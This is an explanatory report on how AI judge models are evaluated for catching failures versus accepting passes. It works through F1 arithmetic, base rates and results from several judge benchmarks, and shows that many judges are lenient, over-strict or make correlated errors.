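F1 scores do not directly show how many failures a judge let through. That number can be worked out if a paper gives both F1 scores and the size of each class. Let *P* be the number of real passes, *Q* the number of real failures, *f* the positive F1 and *g* the negative F1. Since TP = *P* − FN and TN = *Q* − FP, only FN and FP are unknown. Substituting these into the two count formulas and rearranging gives two linear equations:

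(2 − *f*) × FN + *f* × FP = 2*P*(1 − *f*)

*g* × FN + (2 − *g*) × FP = 2*Q*(1 − *g*)

Their solution is

FN = [2*P*(1 − *f*)(2 − *g*) − 2*Qf*(1 − *g*)] / (4 − 2*f* − 2*g*)

FP = [2*Q*(1 − *g*)(2 − *f*) − 2*Pg*(1 − *f*)] / (4 − 2*f* − 2*g*)

For Qwen-2.5-72B on EvalCritic, *P* = 1,005, *Q* = 406, *f* = 0.849 and *g* = 0.278. The formulas give about 14 false rejections and 338 false acceptances. Qwen therefore accepted about 99% of the real passes and rejected about 17% of the real failures.

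The published scores are rounded to three decimals, so the results are approximate. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a way to handle the rounding. Because counts must be whole numbers, a computer can check every possible table of counts for the given class sizes and keep those whose scores round to the published ones. In the paper's example, with 1,000 positive cases, 6,000 negative cases and three published scores, only two tables remain. If none remains, either the scores or the assumed set-up must be wrong.

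For Qwen on EvalCritic exactly one table fits, with 15 false rejections and 338 false acceptances. Four tables fit IF-Critic's scores, with 52 to 56 false rejections and 94 to 97 false acceptances. The same calculation for all the judges, again with the whole checklist in one prompt, gives these estimates for EvalCritic:

| Judge | Real passes accepted | Real failures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
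| IF-Critic | 95% | 77% | 89% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 92% | 71% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 69% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 67% | 85% |
| QwQ-32B | 95% | 56% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 41% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 25% | 77% |
| GLM-4-32B | 98% | 22% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99% | 17% | 75% |
| *Approve everything* | 100% | 0% | 71% |

Wen and colleagues did not publish these percentages, which are calculated from rounded figures. The calculation assumes that each F1 score comes from one pooled table and that every verdict counts. On CFBench, no table with 1,070 cases reproduces Qwen's two scores exactly, although the closest is off by only 0.001. Some detail of the set-up must differ, perhaps how unreadable verdicts were handled, but a discrepancy this small would hardly change the percentages.

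The recovered counts also show that Qwen was a poor judge because it rejected too few responses. It rejected 83 of the 1,411 cases, and 68 of those rejections (about 82%) were correct, so its verdicts were far from random. But the set contained 406 failures, and Qwen passed five out of six of them.

GPT-4.1 has this problem too, although it is not among the lowest-scoring judges. Its positive F1 of 0.883 on EvalCritic is only 0.019 below Gemini-3-Pro's, and its accuracy is about four points lower. Yet it caught 41% of the failures, while Gemini-3-Pro caught 71%.

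### When positive F1 favours the judge that approves everything

Positive F1 can also rank a judge that finds most failures below one that finds none. On TRACE, DeepSeek-R1 had a positive F1 of 0.883 when it judged one constraint at a time, while approving everything would have scored 0.900. According to the recovered counts, DeepSeek-R1 caught 188 or 189 of the 297 failures, or about 64%. It also wrongly rejected about 195 of the 1,337 real passes, which lowered its positive F1 more than catching the failures raised it.

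A simple rule determines when this happens. Positive F1 rises with the ratio of true positives to errors. That ratio is *P*/*Q* for a judge that approves everything and (*P* − FN) / (FP + FN) for any other judge. Replacing FP with *Q* − TN and simplifying shows that a judge has a higher positive F1 than one that approves everything only if

TN / FN > 1 / *p*

On TRACE, 1/*p* is 1.22, so a judge needs at least 1.22 correct rejections for every wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 had about 0.97. Accuracy requires slightly less, only more correct rejections than wrong ones, but DeepSeek-R1 narrowly missed that too, scoring about 81.5% against 81.8% for approving everything. Its negative F1 was 0.555 and its average was 0.719, well above the average of 0.450 for approving everything.

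This is the only one of the 68 positive F1 scores in the evaluation that falls below the baseline of approving everything. But QwQ-32B, also judging one constraint at a time on TRACE, came within 0.001 of that baseline (0.901) while catching about 64% of the failures. Qwen-2.5-72B, given the whole checklist, had a positive F1 of 0.914 and caught about 21%. Anyone choosing among these three by positive F1 would pick Qwen-2.5-72B, which misses the most failures.

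Lipton and colleagues suggest that when a trivial system scores 0.9, a reader can adjust the scale for what counts as good. On TRACE, treating 0.900 as zero would show that Qwen's 0.914 is weak. But it would not correct the order of the judges, and DeepSeek-R1 would get a negative score.

A benchmark can avoid the problem by also publishing error rates. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests eight judges on whether a cited source is relevant and whether it supports the claim attached to it, with 624 cases for each question. Its main measures are positive F1 and Cohen's kappa, but it also reports the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of bad citations that the judge accepted. This rate equals 1 minus the true negative rate, so readers can spot a judge that approves nearly everything without having to reconstruct its errors. The benchmark uses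 average F1 when it compares quality and cost.

### What an average hides when it appears alone

Negative F1 is the part of the average that exposes a lenient judge. If a paper publishes only the average, readers can no longer tell which class the errors affect. Two results on TRACE have almost the same average:

| | GPT-4.1, whole checklist | DeepSeek-R1, one constraint at a time |
|---|---|---|
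| Positive F1 | 0.923 | 0.883 |
| Negative F1 | 0.517 | 0.555 |
| Average F1 | 0.720 | 0.719 |
| Real failures rejected (recovered) | 39% | 64% |
| Real passes wrongly rejected (recovered) | 3% | 15% |

GPT-4.1 passed 181 flawed cases and rejected 36 sound ones, while DeepSeek-R1 passed about 108 flawed cases and rejected about 195 sound ones. The two would behave very differently as sources of training rewards, but the average doesn't show this. Even the separate F1 scores understate the contrast, because DeepSeek-R1's many false rejections lower its precision on failures and therefore its negative F1.

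Averaging over several test sets hides even more detail. Qwen-2.5-72B's overall score of 0.641 is an average of eight scores, four of which are positive F1 scores of at least 0.849. A reader who doesn't know that approving everything scores 0.431 and guessing scores about 0.5 could mistake 0.641 for moderate skill on both classes.

Lipton and colleagues found an extreme case of a good average despite useless predictions for some terms. They built a program to tag biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853, and tuned it to maximise the average F1 over all the terms. The program performed well overall, but it assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. It had no useful information about these terms, and F1 for such a term is highest when the program assigns it to every article. An average over passes and failures can hide a fault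 in the same way.

Wen and colleagues publish only averages when they compare differently trained versions of IF-Critic. These averages show which versions are better overall, but not whether they catch more failures or wrongly reject fewer passes. One average also conflicts with the main results. It is 0.861 for the finished judge on EvalCritic, but the separate scores of 0.927 and 0.806 average to 0.867. Readers can notice this small difference only because the paper reports the two separate scores elsewhere.

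## What do other tests find about judges on passes and on failures?

Five other tests cover different judges, tasks and kinds of failure. In most of them, as in the IF-Critic evaluation, a judge's score on passes is a poor guide to how well it catches failures. Two also include judges that reject too many responses that should pass.

### IF-RewardBench: ordinary responses with human labels

*IF-RewardBench*, by largely the same researchers, is the test most similar to the IF-Critic evaluation. Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions from real use, 14 existing benchmarks, and a model that added constraints to simple requests. Sixteen language models wrote the 6,011 responses, and all the responses to each instruction came from the same model so that they would differ less in style. Each instruction has about five constraints, which gives roughly 32,000 cases, 74.6% of them passes.

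The failures are natural, in the sense that the models were trying to follow the instructions and fell short. Each judge received the whole checklist in one prompt. For comparison, people who had not worked on the gold labels judged the same cases. The averages in the last column are calculated from the two published scores:

| Judge | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human checkers* | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.834 |
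| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.795 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.781 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.706 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.689 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.660 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.854 | 0.393 | 0.624 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.595 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.590 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.565 |
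| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.546 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.524 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.476 |

Qwen-2.5-7B scores 0.108 lower than Gemini-3-Pro on positive F1 and 0.530 lower on negative F1. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 differ by only 0.005 on positive F1 but by 0.114 on negative F1.

At this base rate, approving everything would give a positive F1 of about 0.85, or slightly less because the scores are averages over examples. Seven of the 14 judges score 0.854 or lower. Rejecting everything would give a negative F1 of about 0.40, perhaps slightly less, and six of those seven judges are clearly below that too. Their verdicts still contain some information, since neither approving everything nor rejecting everything could bring the average of the two F1 scores much above 0.43.

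Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest positive F1 in the table but a higher negative F1 than Qwen-2.5-72B. It probably rejects more responses, many of them wrongly.

Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.014 below the human checkers on passes and 0.063 below them on failures. The gap on failures depends on the type of instruction. On single-turn instructions, the human checkers scored 0.782 and Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.693. In longer conversations, the gap was smaller because the human checkers found the task harder and dropped to 0.710, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed at about the same level, with 0.688.

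The IF-Critic evaluation also tested four of these judges: Gemini-3-Pro, QwQ-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They rank in the same order on failures here as on all four IF-Critic test sets. This agreement is reassuring, but the two evaluations are not fully independent because they share researchers and a prompting method.

### PRMBench: errors inserted into sound reasoning

In *PRMBench*, judges mark individual steps of solutions to maths problems. Song and colleagues took solutions that human annotators had marked as correct throughout and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to contain a particular kind of error, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a theorem that does not apply. *PRMBench* has 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found the changes correct and reasonable in over 92% of them.

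One inserted error shows how hard these steps can be to catch. A solution needs the product of two squared sines, but the altered version includes several steps on the formula for a sum of sines and still reaches the right answer. Math-Shepherd-7B, a model trained to score reasoning steps, gave the first seven faulty steps 64 to 79 points out of 100, and the seven sound steps before them 77 to 88.

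Song and colleagues published the share of sound steps that six models accepted and the share of faulty steps that they caught. Those shares can be turned into F1 scores, because on average 2.1 of the 13.4 steps in a solution are faulty, which puts the base rate at about 84%. The two F1 columns below are calculated in this way, and the last column is the benchmark's own combined score, the PRMScore:

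| Judge | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps caught | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 0.90 | 0.48 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.87 | 0.47 | 66.8 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1% | 48.4% | 0.84 | 0.37 | 60.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.91 | 0.29 | 60.0 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 54.2 |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 0.45 | 0.29 | 36.2 |
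| *Approve everything* | 100% | 0% | 0.92 | 0 | 45.8 |

For the first five models, the mean of the two calculated F1 scores is within 0.2 points of the published PRMScore. The PRMScore is therefore, in effect, the average F1 multiplied by 100, although its formula allows unequal weights.

RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, which was trained specifically to score reasoning steps, missed 87% of the faulty ones. Its positive F1 is still higher than GPT-4o's, but a judge that approved every step would score higher on positive F1 than all six models. On PRMScore, GPT-4o is 12.6 points ahead of RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B.

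The published comparison lists random guessing at 50.0, but tossing a coin for each step would score about 43 at this base rate. It also lists Skywork-7B at 36.2, while the paper's main results give 65.1. Models of this type give each step a number, and a cut-off turns that number into a verdict, so a different cut-off may explain the discrepancy.

Three volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 problems, 15 points above the best model. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gap applies to judges from that period.

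In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to build 2,995 flawed solutions. GPT-4o inserted the errors, and Gemini-2.5-Pro discarded cases where it did not find a plausible error of the intended type. The best model trained to score steps reached 68.0 overall. Gemini-2.5-Pro was also one of the judges tested, and it probably had an advantage because its own filtering had removed errors it could not recognise.

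### MedPRMBench: judges that reject too much

A judge can also fail by rejecting nearly everything. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same idea to medical reasoning, provides clear examples. It has 6,500 questions, each with a sound chain of reasoning and an altered one. Three language models inserted errors of 14 types, including a skipped safety check and an invented test result, and a panel of 86 physicians reviewed the cases. One altered chain relies on a blood test that the patient never had but still reaches the correct diagnosis.

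The main score is average F1 with equal weights. A control model that approved every step scored 38.5. Since the average for approving everything is *p* / (1 + *p*), about 63% of the steps must be sound. The F1 scores in this table are calculated from that base rate and the published shares, all for the altered chains:

| Judge | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps caught | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Published average |
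|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3% | 79.0% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1% | 82.5% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 64.0% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 67.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.4% | 75.0% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 47.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 96.4% | 9.7% | 0.77 | 0.17 | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.9% | 85.7% | 0.26 | 0.53 | 39.0 |
| *Approve everything* | 100% | 0% | 0.77 | 0 | 38.5 |
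| *Reject everything* | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.54 | 27.2 |

QwQ-32B caught the largest share of faulty steps of any judge in the table, but only because it rejected almost everything, including 84% of the sound steps. Its negative F1 is slightly below the score for rejecting every step, and its average is half a point above the score for approving every step. QwQ-32B therefore gets a low average, as does a judge that rarely rejects.

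Positive F1 doesn't separate good judges from bad ones on this test. Claude Opus 4.5 catches 82.5% of the faulty steps, Meditron3-8B catches 9.7%, and a program that approves everything catches none, yet all three score 0.77. The average separates Claude from the other two, but not Meditron3-8B from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has the opposite fault and nearly the same average. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of errors caught and the rate of false alarms alongside the average.

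QwQ-32B had the opposite tendency on instruction following, missing many failures in the EvalCritic set. A judge's leniency therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The format of the verdicts may also affect it. In the medical test, QwQ-32B and five other open models had to give exactly one label per step, which Zheng and colleagues note differs from writing an ordinary critique.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also lean towards rejection in this test, though much less. Both are right more often on faulty steps than on sound ones.

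### SEQUOR: answers written to break a constraint

The judges in *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) recognised failures better than passes. *SEQUOR* uses a judge model to score how well models keep following constraints in long conversations. To choose the judge, Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. They had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each write two answers to every pair, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one to violate it. They used the intended result as the gold label and checked some of the answers by hand.

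The F1 scores here are calculated from the published percentages, with unreadable verdicts counted as errors:

| Judge | Compliant answers accepted | Violating answers rejected | Positive F1 | Negative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 87.9% | 98.4% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 84.9% | 98.1% | 0.91 | 0.92 |

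The judges score nearly the same on violations but differ by up to six points on compliant answers. Half of the answers are violations, but this explains only a small part of why negative F1 is higher than in the other tests. If 74.6% of the answers were compliant, as in *IF-RewardBench*, GLM-4.7's negative F1 would still be 0.88.

Deliberate violations are probably much easier to spot than accidental ones, because a model told to break a word limit can exceed it by a wide margin, while a model trying to keep to it may miss by three words. Canaverde and colleagues also made the task easier by keeping only constraints on which three of the four judges in the table usually agreed.

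The 85% to 91% acceptance rates may understate how well the judges recognise compliant answers. A model told to satisfy a constraint sometimes fails, and a judge that correctly rejects its answer is then marked wrong.

### UDHRBench: violations in reasonable-sounding language

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) requires responses to respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers, with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics, wrote 1,124 questions and labelled the answers of four chatbots. They designed the questions to provoke mistakes, but did not tell the chatbots to violate the declaration. One question was whether a state may accept a death row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. A chatbot answered yes, citing respect for the prisoner's autonomy, and the two researchers marked this as a violation because consent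 cannot make such experiments lawful.

The judges had to choose between "aligned" and "misaligned", which correspond to pass and failure. Raad and colleagues treat violations as the positive class, so the counts below are converted. They come from the prompt that mentions principles from the declaration but gives no examples:

| Judge | Missed violations | False alarms | Failures caught | Positive F1 | Negative F1 |
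|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 112 of 1,098 | 252 of 2,258 | 90% | 0.917 | 0.844 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 198 of 1,098 | 195 of 2,258 | 82% | 0.913 | 0.821 |
| Grok-4-1-fast | 229 of 1,098 | 153 of 2,258 | 79% | 0.917 | 0.820 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 318 of 428 | 16 of 1,809 | 26% | 0.915 | 0.397 |

All four positive F1 scores are within 0.004 of each other. Yet Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, missed three quarters of the violations it judged, while GPT-4o-mini missed a tenth.

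Fanar performed worse than its scores suggest. A safety filter blocked a third of its requests, including 61% of those that contained violations and 20% of those that did not. If each blocked request counts as an error, Fanar caught only 10% of all violations.

The other three judges differed in which error they made more often. GPT-4o-mini had more false alarms than missed violations, Grok did the reverse, and Gemini had almost equal numbers of each. According to the paper, Gemini had more missed violations than false alarms under every prompt, but the paper's counts for the shortest prompt are 189 missed violations and 224 false alarms.

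These results leave out responses that the annotators called "partially aligned". Raad and colleagues gave the judges 711 of these borderline cases separately, again allowing only two verdicts. GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% of them misaligned, and Fanar labelled 91% aligned. Apart from Fanar, the judges differed far more on these cases than on the clear ones. Including borderline cases in the main test would probably have lowered the scores, whichever label the annotators chose.

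### Can scores from different kinds of failure be compared?

Some of the differences between tests come from their base rates, which can be removed by calculation. The table below takes one high-scoring judge from each test and works out what its negative F1 would be if 74.6% of the cases were passes, with the same shares of passes accepted and failures caught:

| Test | Where the failures come from | Base rate | Judge | Negative F1 at 74.6% passes |
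|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SEQUOR* | A model was told to break the constraint | 50% | GLM-4.7 | 0.88 |
| *UDHRBench* | Natural answers to provocative questions, borderline cases removed | 67% | GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 |
| *IF-RewardBench* | Natural attempts to follow instructions | 75% | Gemini-3-Pro | 0.68 |
| *MedPRMBench* | Errors inserted into medical reasoning | 63% | GPT-5.4 | 0.62 |
| *PRMBench* | Errors inserted into maths solutions | 84% | GPT-4o | 0.56 |

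The remaining differences are large and do not match the strength of the judges. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scores well above Gemini-3-Pro, released more than a year later. GPT-4o-mini is very unlikely to be the better judge, but its test is easier in at least one respect, because each case involves a single question and ambiguous answers have been removed. A negative F1 of 0.8 can therefore be ordinary on one test and better than human performance on another.

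Inserted errors are not always easier to find than natural ones, although both tests with inserted errors are at the bottom of the table. *MedPRMBench* offers a more direct comparison, because Zheng and colleagues ran the same judge, trained on their medical data, on two maths tests. It caught 53% of the errors in *ProcessBench*, which models had made on their own, but only 25% of the inserted errors in *PRMBench*. It accepted at least 95% of the sound steps in both. Part of the reason may be that *PRMBench* labels redundant steps as faulty even when everything in them is true, so a judge that looks only for false statements will miss them.

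Judges also tend to score lower when the errors are less obvious. Zheng and colleagues picked out 700 altered chains in which the final answer had not changed and the errors were less severe. Eight of the nine leading commercial and open models scored lower on these chains than on the full test, by 1.5 points on average, and GPT-5.4 dropped by 2.6. They caution that constructed errors may differ from mistakes in real clinical reasoning, and suggest testing on natural errors to see whether the results carry over.

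Comparing judges within a single test is safer, since every judge faces the same failures, apart from those a safety filter blocks. Of the two tests with natural failures, *IF-RewardBench* is the better guide to how a judge would perform on everyday instructions. *SEQUOR* can show that a judge understands a constraint and recognises a blatant violation, but a 98% detection rate there is weak evidence that the judge would catch near misses.

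### Newer judges

The most recent judge with separate results for passes and failures in these tests is GPT-5.4, which was in use by June 2026. Judges released since then may do considerably better than the figures above.

Strong models from the first half of 2026 still made both kinds of error. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests judges on tasks that models carry out with tools and files, and describes some of the judges' mistakes. One requirement was that text shown to the user be in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English response because it matched the language of the user's request. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake when it rejected a sound answer for not explicitly calling a filter a "necessary" safeguard, which the requirement had not asked for. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often each error occurs.

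*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (October 2026) compares different versions of a checklist and includes Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. It reports the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail, rather than accuracy. An output passes only if the judge answers yes to every check, so both rates depend on the checklist as well as the judge. A flawed output may pass because the judge overlooked the flaw or because no check covered it.

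## Why do general-purpose models score low on failures?

A judge can have a low negative F1 because it accepts too many flawed responses, because it rejects too many sound ones, or because the test contains few failures. Dividing the top and bottom of the count formula by the number of real failures shows how these causes combine:

negative F1 = 2 × TNR / [1 + TNR + (1 − TPR) × *p* / (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the base rate, so *p* / (1 − *p*) is the number of real passes for every real failure. Leniency lowers the TNR and strictness lowers the TPR. A high base rate makes each percentage point of passes wrongly rejected count more against negative F1.

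### When failures are rare

Take a judge that is right about 90% of passes and 90% of failures. Its results on 1,000 cases depend on how many of them pass:

| Base rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | Passes wrongly rejected | Positive F1 | Negative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 225 | 25 | 75 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
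| 95% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

At a base rate of 95% the judge still catches nine failures in ten, but 95 of its 140 rejections are wrong. It would have to accept 98.4% of the passes, instead of 90%, to keep the negative F1 of 0.82 that it had at a base rate of 75%.

The base rate of passes rises as models improve. A developer who tests the same judge every year on the newest models' responses could therefore see the judge's negative F1 fall, even if it recognises passes and failures as well as before.

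The base rate affects negative F1 only through wrong rejections. If a judge never rejects a sound response, its negative F1 is 2 × TNR / (1 + TNR) at any base rate. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never rejects a sound response on EvalCritic, so with equal numbers of passes and failures, its negative F1 would rise only from 0.278 to 0.283. Gemini-3-Pro wrongly rejected about 8% of the passes, and its score would rise from 0.742 to 0.79. The base rate therefore explains a little of Gemini's shortfall and almost none of Qwen's.

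### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Language models corrected each program and wrote feedback on particular lines. The judges then decided whether each piece of feedback was valid. Feedback was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not in the student's program.

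Human experts labelled all 5,973 feedback items from six models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Labelling the feedback from five of these models took about 200 hours. Fourteen models then served as judges, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share.

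Jain and colleagues did not report F1 scores, but the published rates are enough to estimate them. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would have a positive F1 of 0.95 and a negative F1 of 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Pro's negative F1 would be only 0.30, although it caught more than twice as many failures. The set has about 12 valid items for every invalid one, so the valid items Gemini wrongly rejected cancel out nearly all of that advantage. On an evenly split set, the first judge's negative F1 would be 0.39 and Gemini's would be 0.63.

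Because the judges were lenient, they generally overestimated the share of feedback items that were valid. In the largest single error, however, one judge underestimated the share for Qwen Coder Plus, putting it at 75.2% when the experts had found 92.8% valid.

About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because a judge didn't follow the required output format or didn't reproduce the feedback exactly. Automatic repairs reduced this to 3.5%. Missing verdicts add some uncertainty to the rates but cannot explain a gap of more than 70 points between passes and failures.

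### Do judges miss the same failures?

If the judges made unrelated mistakes, combining their verdicts should help. Jain and colleagues tried a majority vote, which caught 19.2% of the invalid items, and a veto, which rejected an item if at least four of the 14 judges did. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

The majority vote would do poorly even if the judges erred independently, so its poor result alone does not show that they miss the same failures. Each judge catches only a quarter of the failures, and if all 14 erred independently, seven or more would reject only about 4% of the failures. The vote actually caught 19.2%, so the judges do tend to catch the same ones.

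The veto results are better evidence that the judges miss the same failures. If the judges were independent and each had a TNR of 25%, about 48% of the failures would get at least four rejections, but only 30.9% did. Stronger evidence is that all 14 judges missed the same 26% or 29% of the invalid items (the paper gives both figures). Independent judges would all miss the same item about 2% of the time, or about 10% if each caught only 15% of the failures.

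Two later papers found shared errors on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A unanimous "pass" from a large panel is therefore much weaker evidence than the same verdict from as many independent judges.

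### Example verdicts in the prompt

Prompts for judges often contain a few worked examples, each with a verdict. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of verdicts affects a judge's leniency. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether a model's answer to a question about a video matched the reference answer. They changed only the four examples in the prompt.

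Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements. On the first dataset, NExT-QA, 56.5% of the answers were passes. The F1 scores below are calculated from the published error counts:

| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted | False acceptances | False rejections | Positive F1 | Negative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 3 failures | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
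| 2 passes, 2 failures | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2 passes, 2 failures (other examples) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 3 passes, 1 failure | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

With three passes among the examples, the judge accepted 86% of the answers, and its negative F1 dropped to 0.37. Three failures among the examples did not make it strict. The pattern was the same on the second dataset, where the judge accepted 83% of answers with three passes and 64% with three failures, compared with 63.5% in the human labels. The most lenient prompt also produced the highest positive F1 on both datasets.

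Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so examples of passes strengthened this tendency, while examples of failures first had to overcome it. They could have tested this explanation by recording the probabilities behind the verdicts, but did not. With balanced examples, the judge accepted about as many answers as the annotators did, so its acceptance rate does not show the supposed tendency.

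The evidence is also limited to one small judge and one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the set with three passes had a different mix of question types. Still, the judge graded the same answers under every prompt, so the prompt must have caused the change. The worked example that Jain and colleagues print from their judge prompt has a "valid" verdict, which may have made their 14 judges somewhat more lenient.

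### Agreement bias

Leniency also appears in tests where most cases are failures. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge about 1,300 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites and desktop computers. The judges saw screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. The agents succeeded in 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks, so a shortage of failures cannot explain the judges' leniency.

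All 14 model configurations recognised successes better than failures. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 96% of successful attempts but caught only 40% of failed ones. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was more balanced, accepting 86% of successes and catching 78% of failures. In one task, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It put the first search result in the cart without sorting by price or checking out, and the judge marked the task as completed.

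Andrade and colleagues call this tendency agreement bias. It persisted across 28 ways of asking for a score. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the same judge raised the share of failed web attempts caught only from 47% to 48%. The judges could describe a successful attempt well when asked beforehand, yet they often wrote reasoning that justified the agent's mistakes, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the bias.

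Judges also caught fewer failed web attempts, 36% instead of 47%, when they had to choose between success and failure. The main set-up let them answer "partial success", which counted as a failure. Judges seem to give the agent the benefit of the doubt in some cases. This is a concern for F1 scores, which require a two-way verdict.

A preference for the word "yes" does not seem to explain the low scores on failures. Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, first with two neutral options and then in a yes/no form. On the English questions, the yes/no form raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also favoured "no" when asked whether they *disagreed* with a statement, where "no" meant agreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. None of the questions asked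 a model to assess another model's work, so the results leave open whether judges defer to a response because it looks competent.

### Errors that are hard to see

Some failures are harder to notice, and stronger models make more of them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge solutions from all 15. The gold labels came from the known answers.

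On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed this pattern. Zhou and colleagues measured this rate, the TNR, only on problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once, so harder problems cannot account for the drop.

The types of error may explain the low scores. Weaker solvers often contradicted themselves or made other surface mistakes. Stronger solvers might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looked sound. A separate model checked the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger solvers.

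Stronger solvers can lower a judge's negative F1 by making fewer errors and by making errors that are harder to catch. But judges also accepted slightly more of the correct solutions from stronger solvers, which means fewer wrong rejections and raises negative F1.

Some errors are also hard to notice without counting. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an instruction asks for three points of at most 12 words each. The response looks compliant, but its points have 14, 14 and 15 words. When preparing the training data for IF-Critic, they used a program to measure the relevant text and asked DeepSeek-R1 to revise its verdicts on length limits based on the measurements.

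When they left out this step, the trained judge's average F1 fell by 0.034 to 0.070, depending on the test set. On three of the four sets, this was the largest drop from removing any single filtering step. DeepSeek-R1 must therefore have made enough counting errors to affect the judge's training. Wen and colleagues published only average F1 for this comparison, so it is unclear whether miscounting mainly led to false acceptances or false rejections.

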